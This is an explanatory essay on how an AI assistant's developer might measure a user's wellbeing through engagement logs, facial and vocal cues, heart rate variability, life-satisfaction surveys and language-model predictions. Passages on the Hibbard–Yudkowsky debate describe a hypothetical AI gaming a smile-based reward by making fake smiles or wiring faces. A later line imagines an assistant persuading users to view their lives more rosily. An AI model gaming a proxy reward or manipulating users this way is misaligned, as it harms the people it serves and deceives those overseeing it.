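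The people whose feeds were filtered also became lonelier. The effect on mental health was larger for those who saw more posts from ordinary people rather than big accounts, and it was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic. Even an angry post can keep someone in touch with a friend, and the researchers think the extension removed part of people's social life along with the insults.

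This is one fairly small experiment. A much larger one, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found no effect on wellbeing. It gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. Over six months, the alternatives together reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, and increased use of X by 0.32.

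Use therefore moved in both directions without any detectable change in wellbeing. But these changes amount to about twenty seconds a day, so they are a weak test of whether time on a platform matters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes in ranking usually move broad measures like wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Most experiments are too small to detect an effect of that size. Studies in which people stop using a platform altogether test a much bigger change in use, but they can't show which posts helped or harmed people.

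### The case for engagement

Companies still use engagement despite this criticism, partly because other data is scarce. Every session produces engagement data, whereas few people answer surveys or change their settings. Meta found that only 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn that setting on, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default. Companies fill the gaps by predicting how people would have answered surveys. One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically correlated about 0.2 with actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The answers also depend heavily on a question's wording, and hardly anyone chooses less than 4 on a five-point scale.

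Engagement is also hard for an individual to fake. Ruth might give the assistant five stars to be polite, but she probably wouldn't stay up until 1 a.m. using it for that reason. Publishers can manipulate engagement more easily. In 2019, Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of its most popular pages for American Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly copied posts that had already done well. A small share of users also produces most of the engagement, so a system that learns from the total learns mostly about them.

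The strongest argument for using engagement data is that long-term measurements correct some of the errors in short-term ones, because clickbait seems to attract people only until they tire of it. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing many of its quality filters for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

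Return visits are a better substitute for wellbeing than clicks, but they share the weaknesses of other choices. Parfit's addict comes back every morning, and the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment stayed on TikTok partly because everyone else did. Behavior that predicts return visits can also be a poor sign of what people value. Participants in the workshop thought that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment, were especially good for retention, but on X, replying was the form of engagement that matched people's values least.

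Chronological feeds are not an obvious improvement either. In the 2020 experiments, they increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, although the ranked feeds they replaced used quality filters as well as engagement. The more promising approach is to keep the engagement data and use a smaller amount of other evidence to interpret them. Companies may be slow to do this because many tie their employees' performance measures and incentives to engagement, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out.

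### What Ruth's logs can establish

The assistant's logs reliably show when Ruth used it and for how long. If the company adds a sleep exercise and the logs show she never opens it, the exercise hasn't helped her. If she opens it every night, it has at least held her attention, and the company has a reason to ask whether it works.

The logs cannot show that Ruth's use was good for her, and for an assistant it is unclear whether heavier use is a good sign or a bad one. A feed has no natural end, but people often come to an assistant with a problem they want to be rid of. If Ruth gets over her partner, starts sleeping and goes back to phoning her sister, she will talk to the assistant less. She will also talk to it less if it makes her feel worse and she gives up on it, and in both cases the company will see a loyal user leaving.

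## What bodies show: faces, voices, heart rate and brain signals

Ruth's face and voice might show whether she is happy or miserable when she leaves the assistant, which the logs can't. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that developers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this learned recognition into more powerful machines as their basic values, rewarding the machines when people are happy and penalising them when people are unhappy.

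The idea is appealing because it doesn't depend on how anyone words a question, and it would work for infants, who can't answer questions. It also started a long argument about what a machine would learn from smiles.

### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued on a mailing list in 2003 that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's machine. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent system would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, friends, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice motivated him, yet he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

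In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered that by the time anyone could build such a system, it would recognise human expressions better than people do, and tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), also by Hibbard, calls the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

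Yudkowsky replies in *Magical Categories* that being able to tell two things apart doesn't settle which of them counts as a smile. Suppose developers label three pictures of smiles "yes", and pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car "no". A rule that includes molecular smiley faces and a rule that excludes them can both fit these labels, because nobody has labelled a molecular smiley face. People reject the first rule because they know what they want the AI to do. If they were sorting paintings, they might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint.

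A system could therefore tell the difference and still value both. This seems a good answer to the charge of contradiction, at least for the 2001 proposal, which fixes the machine's values once it has learned them. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, since a powerful system could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. This is an example of a general problem with training a system to raise a proxy.

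Hibbard had already changed his proposal by then. In 2004 he suggested that the machine should keep learning what happiness looks like, guided by whether people agreed with its judgments, so that they could correct it the first time it mistook a smiley face for a happy person. Yudkowsky thought the machine would then make things that resembled people agreeing.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), Hibbard shifted his focus from immediate pleasure to expressions of long-term life satisfaction. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, objected that an AI could permanently switch on people's pleasure centres and call that life satisfaction. Hibbard (2006) replied that most people wouldn't call it that, and that they recognise life satisfaction in people who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and have curious conversations. He added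 that what people say and the whole way they live also count as expressions of their emotions.

Hibbard's description of a satisfied person is very different from smiles. It reads like an objective list, and a hedonist might think that Powell's people were doing very well. It also loses much of the original idea's practical appeal, because a camera can record a smile in a second but no sensor records whether someone's work is meaningful.

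### How often faces match feelings

Even genuine smiles may be poor evidence of wellbeing. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Many people believe that each has its own facial expression, such as a scowl for anger. To identify an emotion, an expression would have to be reliable (appearing most times the emotion occurs) and specific (seldom appearing otherwise) across situations and cultures.

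The largest analysis in the review combined 76 studies of 4,487 people. On average, the expected facial expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The intensity of the expression correlated 0.31 with measures of the emotion, which is better than chance.

Specificity is harder to judge, because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion. Barrett says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about a quarter of the time when they are angry, but they also scowl when they are concentrating.

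The missing number matters a great deal to a learner. Suppose it thinks Ruth is equally likely to be happy or not, and then a camera catches her smiling. Suppose also that she smiles in 22% of her happy moments. If she smiles in only 2% of her other moments, the probability that she is happy becomes

0.22 / (0.22 + 0.02) ≈ 0.92.

If she is a polite person who smiles in 20% of her other moments, it becomes

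0.22 / (0.22 + 0.20) ≈ 0.52.

A smile is strong evidence in the first case but almost worthless in the second. A neutral face would be weak evidence in either case, lowering the probability to 44% or 49%.

Whether people smile may depend more on whether they are with others than on how happy they are. Psychologists have often treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of genuine happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second smiled this way. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone when they smiled. Engaging with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the fighters said they were. Ruth is usually alone with her phone at night, so she may not smile much even when the conversation is going well.

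People produce the expected faces more often when researchers ask them to pose an emotion. Barrett and colleagues suggest that posing may reveal what people believe about expressions rather than how they behave, so software trained on posed photographs could learn the stereotype. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of the 13 emotions covered, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. People who guessed the actors' emotions also gave different answers when they knew the scenario.

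How people read a face also depends on their culture. Americans usually read a wide-eyed, gasping face as fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read it as a threat. When Barrett and colleagues wrote their review, they found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events in small, remote societies.

Faces would be especially useful for infants, but researchers have trouble interpreting their expressions too. In a 1983 study, experimenters gave babies a biscuit, took it away, and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger. The babies could have been confused or just upset. The research team later concluded that such movements showed general distress. This may be good enough for a learner, for which detecting that a baby is unhappy matters more than identifying anger.

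Some evidence about adults is more encouraging. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used neural networks to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences, so faces may contain more information than a list of six standard expressions can capture. But finding such patterns across thousands of videos is much easier than working out how one person feels from a single smile.

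Voices, like faces, are an unreliable guide to emotion. Barrett and colleagues quote Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro as saying that neither facial movements nor vocal cues correspond one-to-one with emotional experiences. Some vocal measures are also crude. In a study of people with dementia who took part in activities with a robot, researchers interested in happiness, joy and excitement analysed how long people spoke. But people can also talk for a long time when they are unhappy, as Ruth does when she talks to the assistant for hours, often because she is miserable.

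### What a heartbeat can reveal

Ruth's smartwatch doesn't need to see her face. Many wearables measure heart rate variability, the variation in the time between one heartbeat and the next. A common version takes the difference between each interval and the one before it, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. If four successive intervals last 800, 850, 810 and 860 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −40 and 50, so the result is

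√((50² + 40² + 50²) / 3) ≈ 47 milliseconds.

The parasympathetic nervous system, which is active during rest, tends to increase this variability, and prolonged stress tends to reduce it. Higher variability should therefore go with feeling better. Researchers can test this by comparing different people, to see whether those with higher variability are generally less stressed, or by following the same people over time, to see whether each person's variability is lower after a stressful day. Only the second comparison would help the company find out whether last night's conversation calmed Ruth down.

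*Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables* (Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports both comparisons for five groups of people who wore watches, rings or chest straps. The devices took readings during sleep or just after waking, when movement and coffee interfere least. The table gives the correlations between heart rate variability and reported stress, which should be negative if the theory is right. For the brain injury group, the table uses negative feelings instead of stress.

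| Group | People | Between people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| American office and professional workers | 717 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| German adults with type 1 diabetes | 108 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Dutch student interns | 25 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| American adults, most with a past brain injury | 55 | −0.27 | −0.08 |
| American first-year students | 525 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

Only two of these ten correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero, and one of them, the 0.09, has the wrong sign. Even with a within-person correlation of −0.08, stress and heart rate variability would share less than 1% of their day-to-day variation.

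Good moods were no more closely related to heart rate variability, with within-person correlations of −0.02, 0.04 and −0.04 in the three groups that reported them. Interns with higher variability were less happy on average, although 25 people are too few to conclude much. The interns' heart rate variability was far more sensitive to alcohol, with a within-person correlation of −0.32. If Ruth's reading is low one morning, a learner should probably treat the wine as a likelier cause than the conversation.

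The measure worked better as a sign of lasting health problems. In the diabetes group, people with higher variability had fewer symptoms of depression (correlations of −0.18 and −0.22 on two questionnaires) and less distress about their diabetes (−0.30). Among the American workers, those with higher variability slept slightly better. These results compare different people, so they don't show that Ruth's variability would rise if her depression lifted.

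Part of the difficulty is that heart rate variability differs much more between people than it changes within one person. Researchers describe this with the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variation between people / (variation between people + variation within people).

Stable differences between people accounted for 55% to 89% of the variation in the five groups. In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026), which followed students through 33 weeks, they accounted for 91%. The remaining 9% included the effects of everything that happened to the students from week to week, as well as any device errors.

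*Associations Between Daily Heart Rate Variability and Self-Reported Wellness* (2025), a small study of healthy adults, seems more positive. It followed 41 people for two weeks and collected 424 morning readings. Higher heart rate variability went with lower stress, less fatigue and better sleep. The coefficients were 0.353 for stress and 0.510 for sleep, but these aren't comparable with the correlations above. The statistical model allowed for some people generally giving better ratings than others, but it didn't separate a person's usual heart rate variability from its daily changes. The results may therefore partly reflect differences between people.

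Overnight readings might also miss what happens during a conversation. Hernandez and colleagues mention an earlier study that measured American workers' heart rate variability during the day and did find a small link with the stress they reported at the time. Its researchers concluded that heart rate variability alone might not be enough to detect stress in everyday life.

### Large samples and small effects

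A company with millions of customers could detect much weaker relationships. *Inter- and Intrapersonal Associations Between Physiology and Mental Health* (Presby, Jasinski and colleagues, 2025) compared wristband data with monthly surveys of depression, anxiety and stress. It examined differences between about 172,000 people, and changes within about 3,200 people who had answered at least eight surveys. WHOOP, which makes the wristband, paid all of the researchers at some point during the work.

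Higher heart rate variability went with better mental health both between people and within the same person, as the theory predicts, but none of the relationships was strong. The strongest between people was for resting heart rate, where someone one standard deviation higher reported about 0.09 standard deviations more stress. The strongest within a person was between more physical activity and less depression (−0.04). With samples this large, researchers can be confident that such relationships exist even when they are too weak to be much help in assessing one person.

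The two comparisons sometimes gave opposite results. People who slept longer than others were less depressed, but when the same person slept longer than usual, they tended to be more depressed. The researchers suggest that too little sleep may increase the risk of depression, while sleeping more can be a symptom of it. A learner that relied only on the first pattern would treat Ruth's longer sleep as a sign of recovery, when she might be getting worse.

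None of the bodily measures predicted later changes in mental health, although higher stress in one survey predicted lower heart rate variability at the next. The surveys asked about the previous two to four weeks, so the study could have missed effects that lasted only a few hours or days.

The wristband measures sleep much more accurately than it indicates mood. In laboratory tests, its estimates of sleep duration were off by less than 20 minutes on average. The company could use it to learn that the late conversations shorten Ruth's sleep by two hours a night, without inferring how she feels.

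### Brain signals, arousal and pleasure

According to Barrett and colleagues, no bodily or brain measure reliably and uniquely identifies an emotion either, whether alone or in combination. An angry person's skin may conduct electricity better because of sweat, but it may also conduct it worse or not change. Brain-imaging studies often find a pattern of activity that distinguishes, say, anger from fear, but other studies don't find the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that current instruments may be too crude, or that the patterns may depend on the situation.

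These findings limit a learner less than they first appear to, because it mainly needs to know valence, meaning whether a feeling is good or bad. It doesn't need to distinguish anger from fear to know that Ruth is having a bad evening.

The body usually gives clearer evidence of arousal, or how worked up someone is, than of whether the feeling is pleasant. Ruth's heart might race whether her former partner texts to apologise or to say he is getting married. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (Site and Lipping, 2026) reviews attempts to estimate wellbeing from bodily signals. It includes a study that detected arousal in autistic children on a treadmill with 93% accuracy, but detecting arousal would not show whether the children were enjoying themselves. For a hedonist, a learner that mistakes excitement for panic has mistaken a benefit for a harm.

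### Learning from people's own reports

Some studies in this field report high accuracy. Site and Lipping list one that used wristbands to detect social anxiety in young adults giving impromptu speeches, with 97.5% to 99.5% accuracy. Another detected stress with 95% and 99% accuracy, using recordings of students who watched video clips, took a stress test, meditated and rested. Telling a stress test from meditation is probably much easier than telling a helpful conversation from one that only passed the time. A study of teenagers' daily phone use reported accuracies of 74% to 86% for problems such as anxiety and depression.

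Site and Lipping explain that developers use questionnaires both to train these systems and to check their accuracy. They say it is an open issue how well the questionnaires describe people's mental states. Barrett and colleagues describe the same circularity in research on faces and brains. Scientists need to know when someone is angry before they can look for signs of anger, and they usually find out by asking.

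This limits what these methods can establish. Suppose people tend to say they are fine when they are lonely. A classifier (a program that sorts recordings into categories) trained on their answers will learn to label the bodily signs of loneliness as "fine". It will then repeat their mistake, but its output will seem objective because it is based on sensor readings.

Some errors in people's answers limit a classifier more than others. If the answers are noisy, too high one day and too low the next, the errors partly cancel over thousands of examples. A classifier could then track feelings better than any single answer does, much as the thermometer turned out to be more consistent than touch. But the developer would have trouble proving it. Suppose that people's answers correlate 0.7 with how they really feel. A classifier that detected their feelings perfectly would correlate only 0.7 with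 their answers, so a test of agreement with the questionnaire would rank it below a classifier that reproduced every answer, mistakes included, and correlated 1.

To show that the first classifier was better, the developer would need evidence that didn't share the questionnaire's errors, such as how people behaved later or what their friends noticed. Even without this evidence, sensors can collect data during the hours when nobody is answering questions, and they can help the assistant choose when to ask one. If Ruth's heart rate jumps at midnight, the assistant could ask her what happened.

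### Whether people want to be sensed

Ruth might not welcome the question. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 of the people who had rated AI answers for the PRISM dataset two years earlier what they thought of six ways for an AI to learn about them. Participants rated how useful each method was, how comfortable they were with it and how much control it left them. The study combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

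Methods that relied on people's deliberate input, such as ratings and stated preferences, averaged 74.2, compared with 52.5 for passive methods, which inferred things about people without asking. Bodily responses and psychological characteristics were the least acceptable sources of information, while chat history fell in between. People thought the passive methods were more useful than comfortable, so they seem to have objected partly to the intrusion and not only to the quality of the results.

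These were opinions about personalisation in general, and people might feel differently about a sensor that helped them through a depression. They might also object more strongly if the sensor belonged to their employer. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as faces or heartbeats, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which match Barrett and colleagues' criticisms. It also cites the imbalance of power between the people using such systems and the people they observe.

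Ruth's employer therefore couldn't use such a system to find out whether the breakup was still upsetting her. The ban doesn't cover an assistant she uses at home, so using such a system there would depend more on what she agreed to. On a desire theory, reading her pulse against her wishes could itself make her life slightly worse. An objective list theorist who counts autonomy or privacy as a good could say the same, even if the reading were accurate and Ruth never found out.

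## Survey questions about life satisfaction and feelings

Researchers can ask Ruth how she is instead of reading her pulse. They mainly ask people either to judge their lives (evaluative questions) or to report how they felt at particular times (experience questions).

### The questions and their wording

The most common evaluative question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which people answer from 0 to 10. The Cantril ladder doesn't use the word "satisfied". People picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on (Layard and De Neve, 2023, *The Case for Wellbeing*). The Gallup World Poll puts this question to more than a thousand people a year in nearly every country.

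The Satisfaction with Life Scale has five statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and the last is "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". The other three are about the conditions of the person's life, their satisfaction with it, and whether they have got what matters so far. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) points out that combining five answers cancels some of the random error in each.

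In experience sampling, Ruth's phone would prompt her at irregular times to record what she was doing and how she felt. She would hardly have to remember anything, but the prompts are intrusive and the studies are expensive. The day reconstruction method is a compromise in which Ruth would divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and say what she was doing, whom she was with and how strongly she felt various emotions. Krueger and Schkade had 229 employed women in Texas do this twice, two weeks apart. Each time, the women described about 14 episodes and took 45 to 75 minutes to complete the questionnaire. A life satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds, which is one reason researchers have far more data on it.

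Researchers can combine the episodes into net affect, the average of positive feelings minus negative ones, weighted by how long each episode lasted. Suppose Ruth's positive feelings exceed her negative ones by 2 points during ten hours of work and errands, and by 4 points during two hours with the assistant, but fall 1 point short during four hours alone. Her net affect for the day is

(10 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 4 × (−1)) / 16 = 1.5.

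A company that asked about her feelings only during the conversations would have recorded a 4.

### Judging a life and living it

Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, gave about 4,000 Americans several of these instruments and used factor analysis to see which answers rose and fell together. The evaluative questions formed one group, along with a question about whether the things people do are worthwhile. Positive and negative feelings formed separate groups, rather than opposite ends of one scale, so a single score for Ruth's day wouldn't show that she both laughed at lunch and cried at nine.

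Income correlates more strongly with how people judge their lives than with how they feel. Kapteyn and colleagues found no consistent relationship between income and how people had felt the day before. Researchers disagree about whether feelings stop improving at some level of income. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone said in a 2013 paper that they do (quoted in Plant, *The measurement of wellbeing*, 2019), but Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that feelings keep improving with income above $75,000 a year.

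Children can also affect the two measures differently. Layard and De Neve reproduce results from a day reconstruction study of about 900 Texan women. Net affect averaged 3.0 during both childcare and housework, 3.6 while watching television and 4.0 while socialising. The childcare figure describes how the women felt during that activity, not how they felt about being parents. A mother who enjoys television more than looking after her children may still consider them the best thing in her life, and she can take that into account when she chooses a step on the ladder.

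People's memories of an experience can differ from how it felt at the time. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but still hurt. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which involved more pain but ended less painfully. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, writes that the further back people have to think, the more they rely on beliefs about how such situations usually feel. If Ruth describes the month after her breakup as miserable, she may partly be reporting how she thinks people usually feel after a breakup.

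Reports made at the time largely avoid these problems, but so far they have no clear advantage as measures of someone's usual wellbeing. According to Lucas, general questions agree with friends' reports and other evidence at least as well as day reconstruction does. This may be because people who answer the same question repeatedly start to exaggerate the differences between situations. Friends may also know more about how Ruth's life is going than about how she felt at three o'clock on Tuesday, so comparisons with their reports may favour the general questions.

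### Evidence that the answers are informative

These correlations between two answers from the same people give an idea of how reliable the measures are:

| Measure | Time between answers | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, one question | About an hour | 0.62 | Lucas |
| Life satisfaction, one question | Two weeks | 0.59 | Krueger and Schkade |
| Cantril ladder | About four weeks | 0.71 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
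| Satisfaction with Life Scale | About four weeks | 0.79 | Kapteyn and colleagues |
| Net affect, by day reconstruction | Two weeks | 0.64 | Krueger and Schkade |
| Household income | Two weeks | 0.96 | Krueger and Schkade |

Few people's lives change much in an hour, so most of the difference between a person's answers an hour apart must be noise. In studies that followed people for years, the estimated reliability of a single life satisfaction question was about 0.67 to 0.75.

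That is a lot of noise when the company wants to know about one person. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.2 points and a reliability of 0.7. Among people whose lives have not changed at all, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of

2.2 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 1.7 points.

If Ruth's answer rises from 5 to 6 after a month with the assistant, the company has learned very little. An average over thousands of users would be far more precise, if it is meaningful to average such answers.

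People's ratings of their own wellbeing partly agree with ratings by those who know them. A meta-analysis that Lucas cites found an average correlation of 0.42 between the two. Noise in both sets of ratings lowers this figure.

The answers also change with events much as one would expect. Plant reviews evidence that life satisfaction falls a lot when people lose their jobs. In one study of men, it was already falling before a divorce, as marriages usually deteriorate first. When a wife died, it dropped suddenly, with little decline beforehand. In Finland, people with low life satisfaction were more likely to die by suicide over the next 20 years, even after researchers adjusted for other risk factors.

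Economists can estimate how pleasant an American state is without asking anyone how they feel. If people accept lower wages or higher rents to live somewhere with sunshine, clean air and short commutes, the money they give up indicates how much they value those conditions. In 2010 Andrew Oswald and Stephen Wu ranked the states by the life satisfaction of 1.3 million people, after adjusting for differences in who lived there. Their results correlated about 0.6 with a ranking that economists had made without survey answers about feelings. This agreement is good evidence because the two methods have few errors in common. But it concerns state averages, so one person's score could still be badly wrong.

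Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether people act on the ratings they give. They used about 700,000 observations from yearly surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia. People who were less satisfied with their job, home, partner or health were more likely to change jobs, move, separate or go into hospital, respectively, the following year. Most of these relationships were close to a straight line. The pattern also held when the researchers compared each person with themselves in other years, so it isn't just that restless people give low ratings.

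In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted outcomes such as moving house or changing jobs better than a set of facts about income, work, education and family. The margins were often tiny. For moving house in Germany, the model with the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the facts explained 8.9%. The gap was wider for changing jobs in Britain, where the figures were 4.4% and 2.0%.

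Kaiser and Oswald prefer this test to comparisons with brain activity, which depend on trusting people's reports. Their test covers only rich countries and ratings of parts of life, not life overall. It also relies on people's choices. If someone rates her marriage 3 out of 10 and then leaves, leaving suggests that she meant the rating, but not that it was good for her to leave.

### Mood, weather and the order of questions

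The best-known evidence against life satisfaction surveys comes from the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. They thought people have no ready answer to such a question, so they consult their mood instead. In 1983 they reported that people were much more satisfied with their lives if they had just written about a happy event, or if the researchers contacted them in pleasant weather. The effect disappeared when the researchers drew attention to the cause of the mood, apparently because people then stopped treating their mood as information about their lives.

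Later studies found similar effects when people's favourite football team had won or when they answered in a pleasant room. In a 1988 experiment, people's ratings of their dating and their life satisfaction were much more closely related when the dating question came first. If effects like these were typical, the step Ruth chose on the ladder might depend mainly on how that evening's conversation had gone.

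Lucas gives several reasons to doubt them. The studies of mood averaged only 11 people per condition. Their effects on life satisfaction were typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, at least as large as the effects such methods usually have on mood itself. That is hard to believe, because an influence that works only through mood should affect life satisfaction less than it affects mood. Yap and colleagues repeated the experiments nine times with five to ten times as many people, and found an average effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original size. Another study found no effect of the weather on the life satisfaction of almost a million Americans.

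Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi also failed to reproduce the large effects of question order. They suggest that reminders change little because people nearly always consider their health and relationships when they judge their lives, and don't usually consider something like the local buses relevant even when reminded of it.

Context does sometimes affect answers. In a large Gallup survey, Deaton found that people reported moderately lower life satisfaction after answering questions about politics. Adding a question that brought their attention back to their own lives removed the effect. In the study by Kapteyn and colleagues, answers about happiness "yesterday" were more like judgements of life as a whole, perhaps because the question came straight after one about life satisfaction. Talking about a breakup for an hour probably influences answers more than a few questions about politics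 do, so the company should not ask Ruth for her step on the ladder right after such a conversation.

### Contentment under deprivation

Amartya Sen's objection would apply even to a survey with no noise. He argued that people who have been poor, ill or dominated for years often learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what they cannot have, because constant discontent would be unbearable. Even if they answer sincerely, we may not be able to tell from their answers how badly off they are. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, even though widows were an especially deprived group.

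A woman whose reported life satisfaction recovers after she becomes disabled might really have come to feel better about her life. Or she might feel as bad as she did just after becoming disabled but use the scale differently, so that her 7 now means what her 5 used to mean. That change would make her answers misleading whatever wellbeing is. Plant replies that if people generally reset their scales, their scores would recover after every misfortune. But scores recover after some events and not others, and people with severe disabilities adapt less than people with mild or moderate ones. This is evidence that people don't generally reset their scales, though some may.

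If the woman really feels better, theories of wellbeing differ on whether her high score is a mistake. A hedonist can say that she is doing well again, and that healthy people overestimate how bad her disability is. An objective list theorist can say that she has come to terms with what is still a loss.

People do not fully adapt to the worst conditions. In the Gallup figures for 2017 to 2019 that Layard and De Neve reproduce, the average step on the ladder was 2.6 in Afghanistan and 2.8 in South Sudan, compared with 7.8 in Finland. But averages can hide contented people in terrible circumstances. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, analysed 93,901 people's answers to a 1-to-10 life satisfaction question. Answers varied most among people who placed themselves in their country's lowest income group, with a standard deviation of about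 3.1, compared with about 2.9 if they had picked numbers at random. Many of these people must therefore have answered near the top of the scale, and many others near the bottom.

A life satisfaction survey cannot show which of the poor people who report being satisfied have adapted to deprivation and which have good lives on little money. Asking about particular goods, such as friendship, helps. If Ruth rates her life satisfaction 7 but hasn't seen a friend in a month, a learner has some reason to find out whether she is content alone or has given up on company.

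### A useful measure and an implausible theory

Plant accepts that surveys measure how satisfied people are, and that this probably captures something important about their wellbeing, but he denies that wellbeing consists in being satisfied.

Plant first defends the theory against two objections from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. Haybron argues that people have no settled way to add up the good and bad things in their lives, so any overall judgement is largely arbitrary. Plant answers that, on this theory, people may add them up however they like, because each person is the authority on their own life. Haybron also objects that people can be satisfied with a life that is going badly if they think it is good enough. Plant replies that the theory rules this out, since it holds that judging a life satisfactory is what makes it go well. These replies support the theory more than they support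 the survey, because if Ruth adds things up differently every month, her scores are a poor guide to whether this month went better than the last.

The objection Plant finds decisive is that people could change how well their lives are going merely by changing their standards, like the person who suddenly cares only about being King of England. A defender might count only sincerely held standards. Plant responds with the example of a gay man from a very religious family who wishes he could stop believing that homosexuality is wrong. By his sincere standards his life is going badly, but it seems he should be able to conclude that it is going well. The defender could instead exclude absurd standards, such as judging one's life by whether Paris is the capital of France. But then people would no longer be the authorities on their own lives, which was the theory's main attraction.

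Plant also objects that infants and many animals cannot judge their lives as a whole. A defender might reply that a dog's wellbeing depends on how it would judge its life if it could. Plant thinks that a dog with this ability would be a different creature, and that the same reasoning would give Mount Everest a level of wellbeing. A defender could instead say that wellbeing is happiness for infants and life satisfaction for adults, but would then have to explain why pleasure stops mattering at some point as a child grows up.

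Most survey respondents are adults who don't change their standards overnight, so these objections weaken the theory more than the surveys. Layard and De Neve give practical reasons for mainly using life satisfaction. It covers more than a day or two, and it lets each person decide how much the different parts of life matter, so researchers don't have to choose the weights. Plant leans towards hedonism and would prefer better data on feelings, but he recommends using life satisfaction scores for now. He also worries that a government aiming only at satisfaction might find it easier to persuade people to take a rosier view of their lives than to improve them. Such persuasion might be even easier for an assistant that talks to Ruth every night.

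### Predicting the answers without asking

A company could avoid surveys if a language model could predict people's answers. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicted each person's life satisfaction from a description of their age, income, health, sense of freedom and other characteristics.

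The two best language models were wrong by an average of 1.57 points and the worst by 1.80. An ordinary statistical regression was wrong by 1.37, though it could learn from other respondents' answers. Answers in this survey have a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points, so guessing the average score for everyone would be wrong by about 1.7 or 1.8. The worst language model was probably no better than that. At a reliability of 0.7, the answers are noisy enough that even a perfect judge of people's satisfaction would miss them by about a point.

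The models made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below. They missed most of the differences between countries. Even after the researchers accounted for income, health and other characteristics, national averages ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They were too high for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe and too low for Mexico and Colombia. The models gave too little weight to how free people felt, and most gave too much to education.

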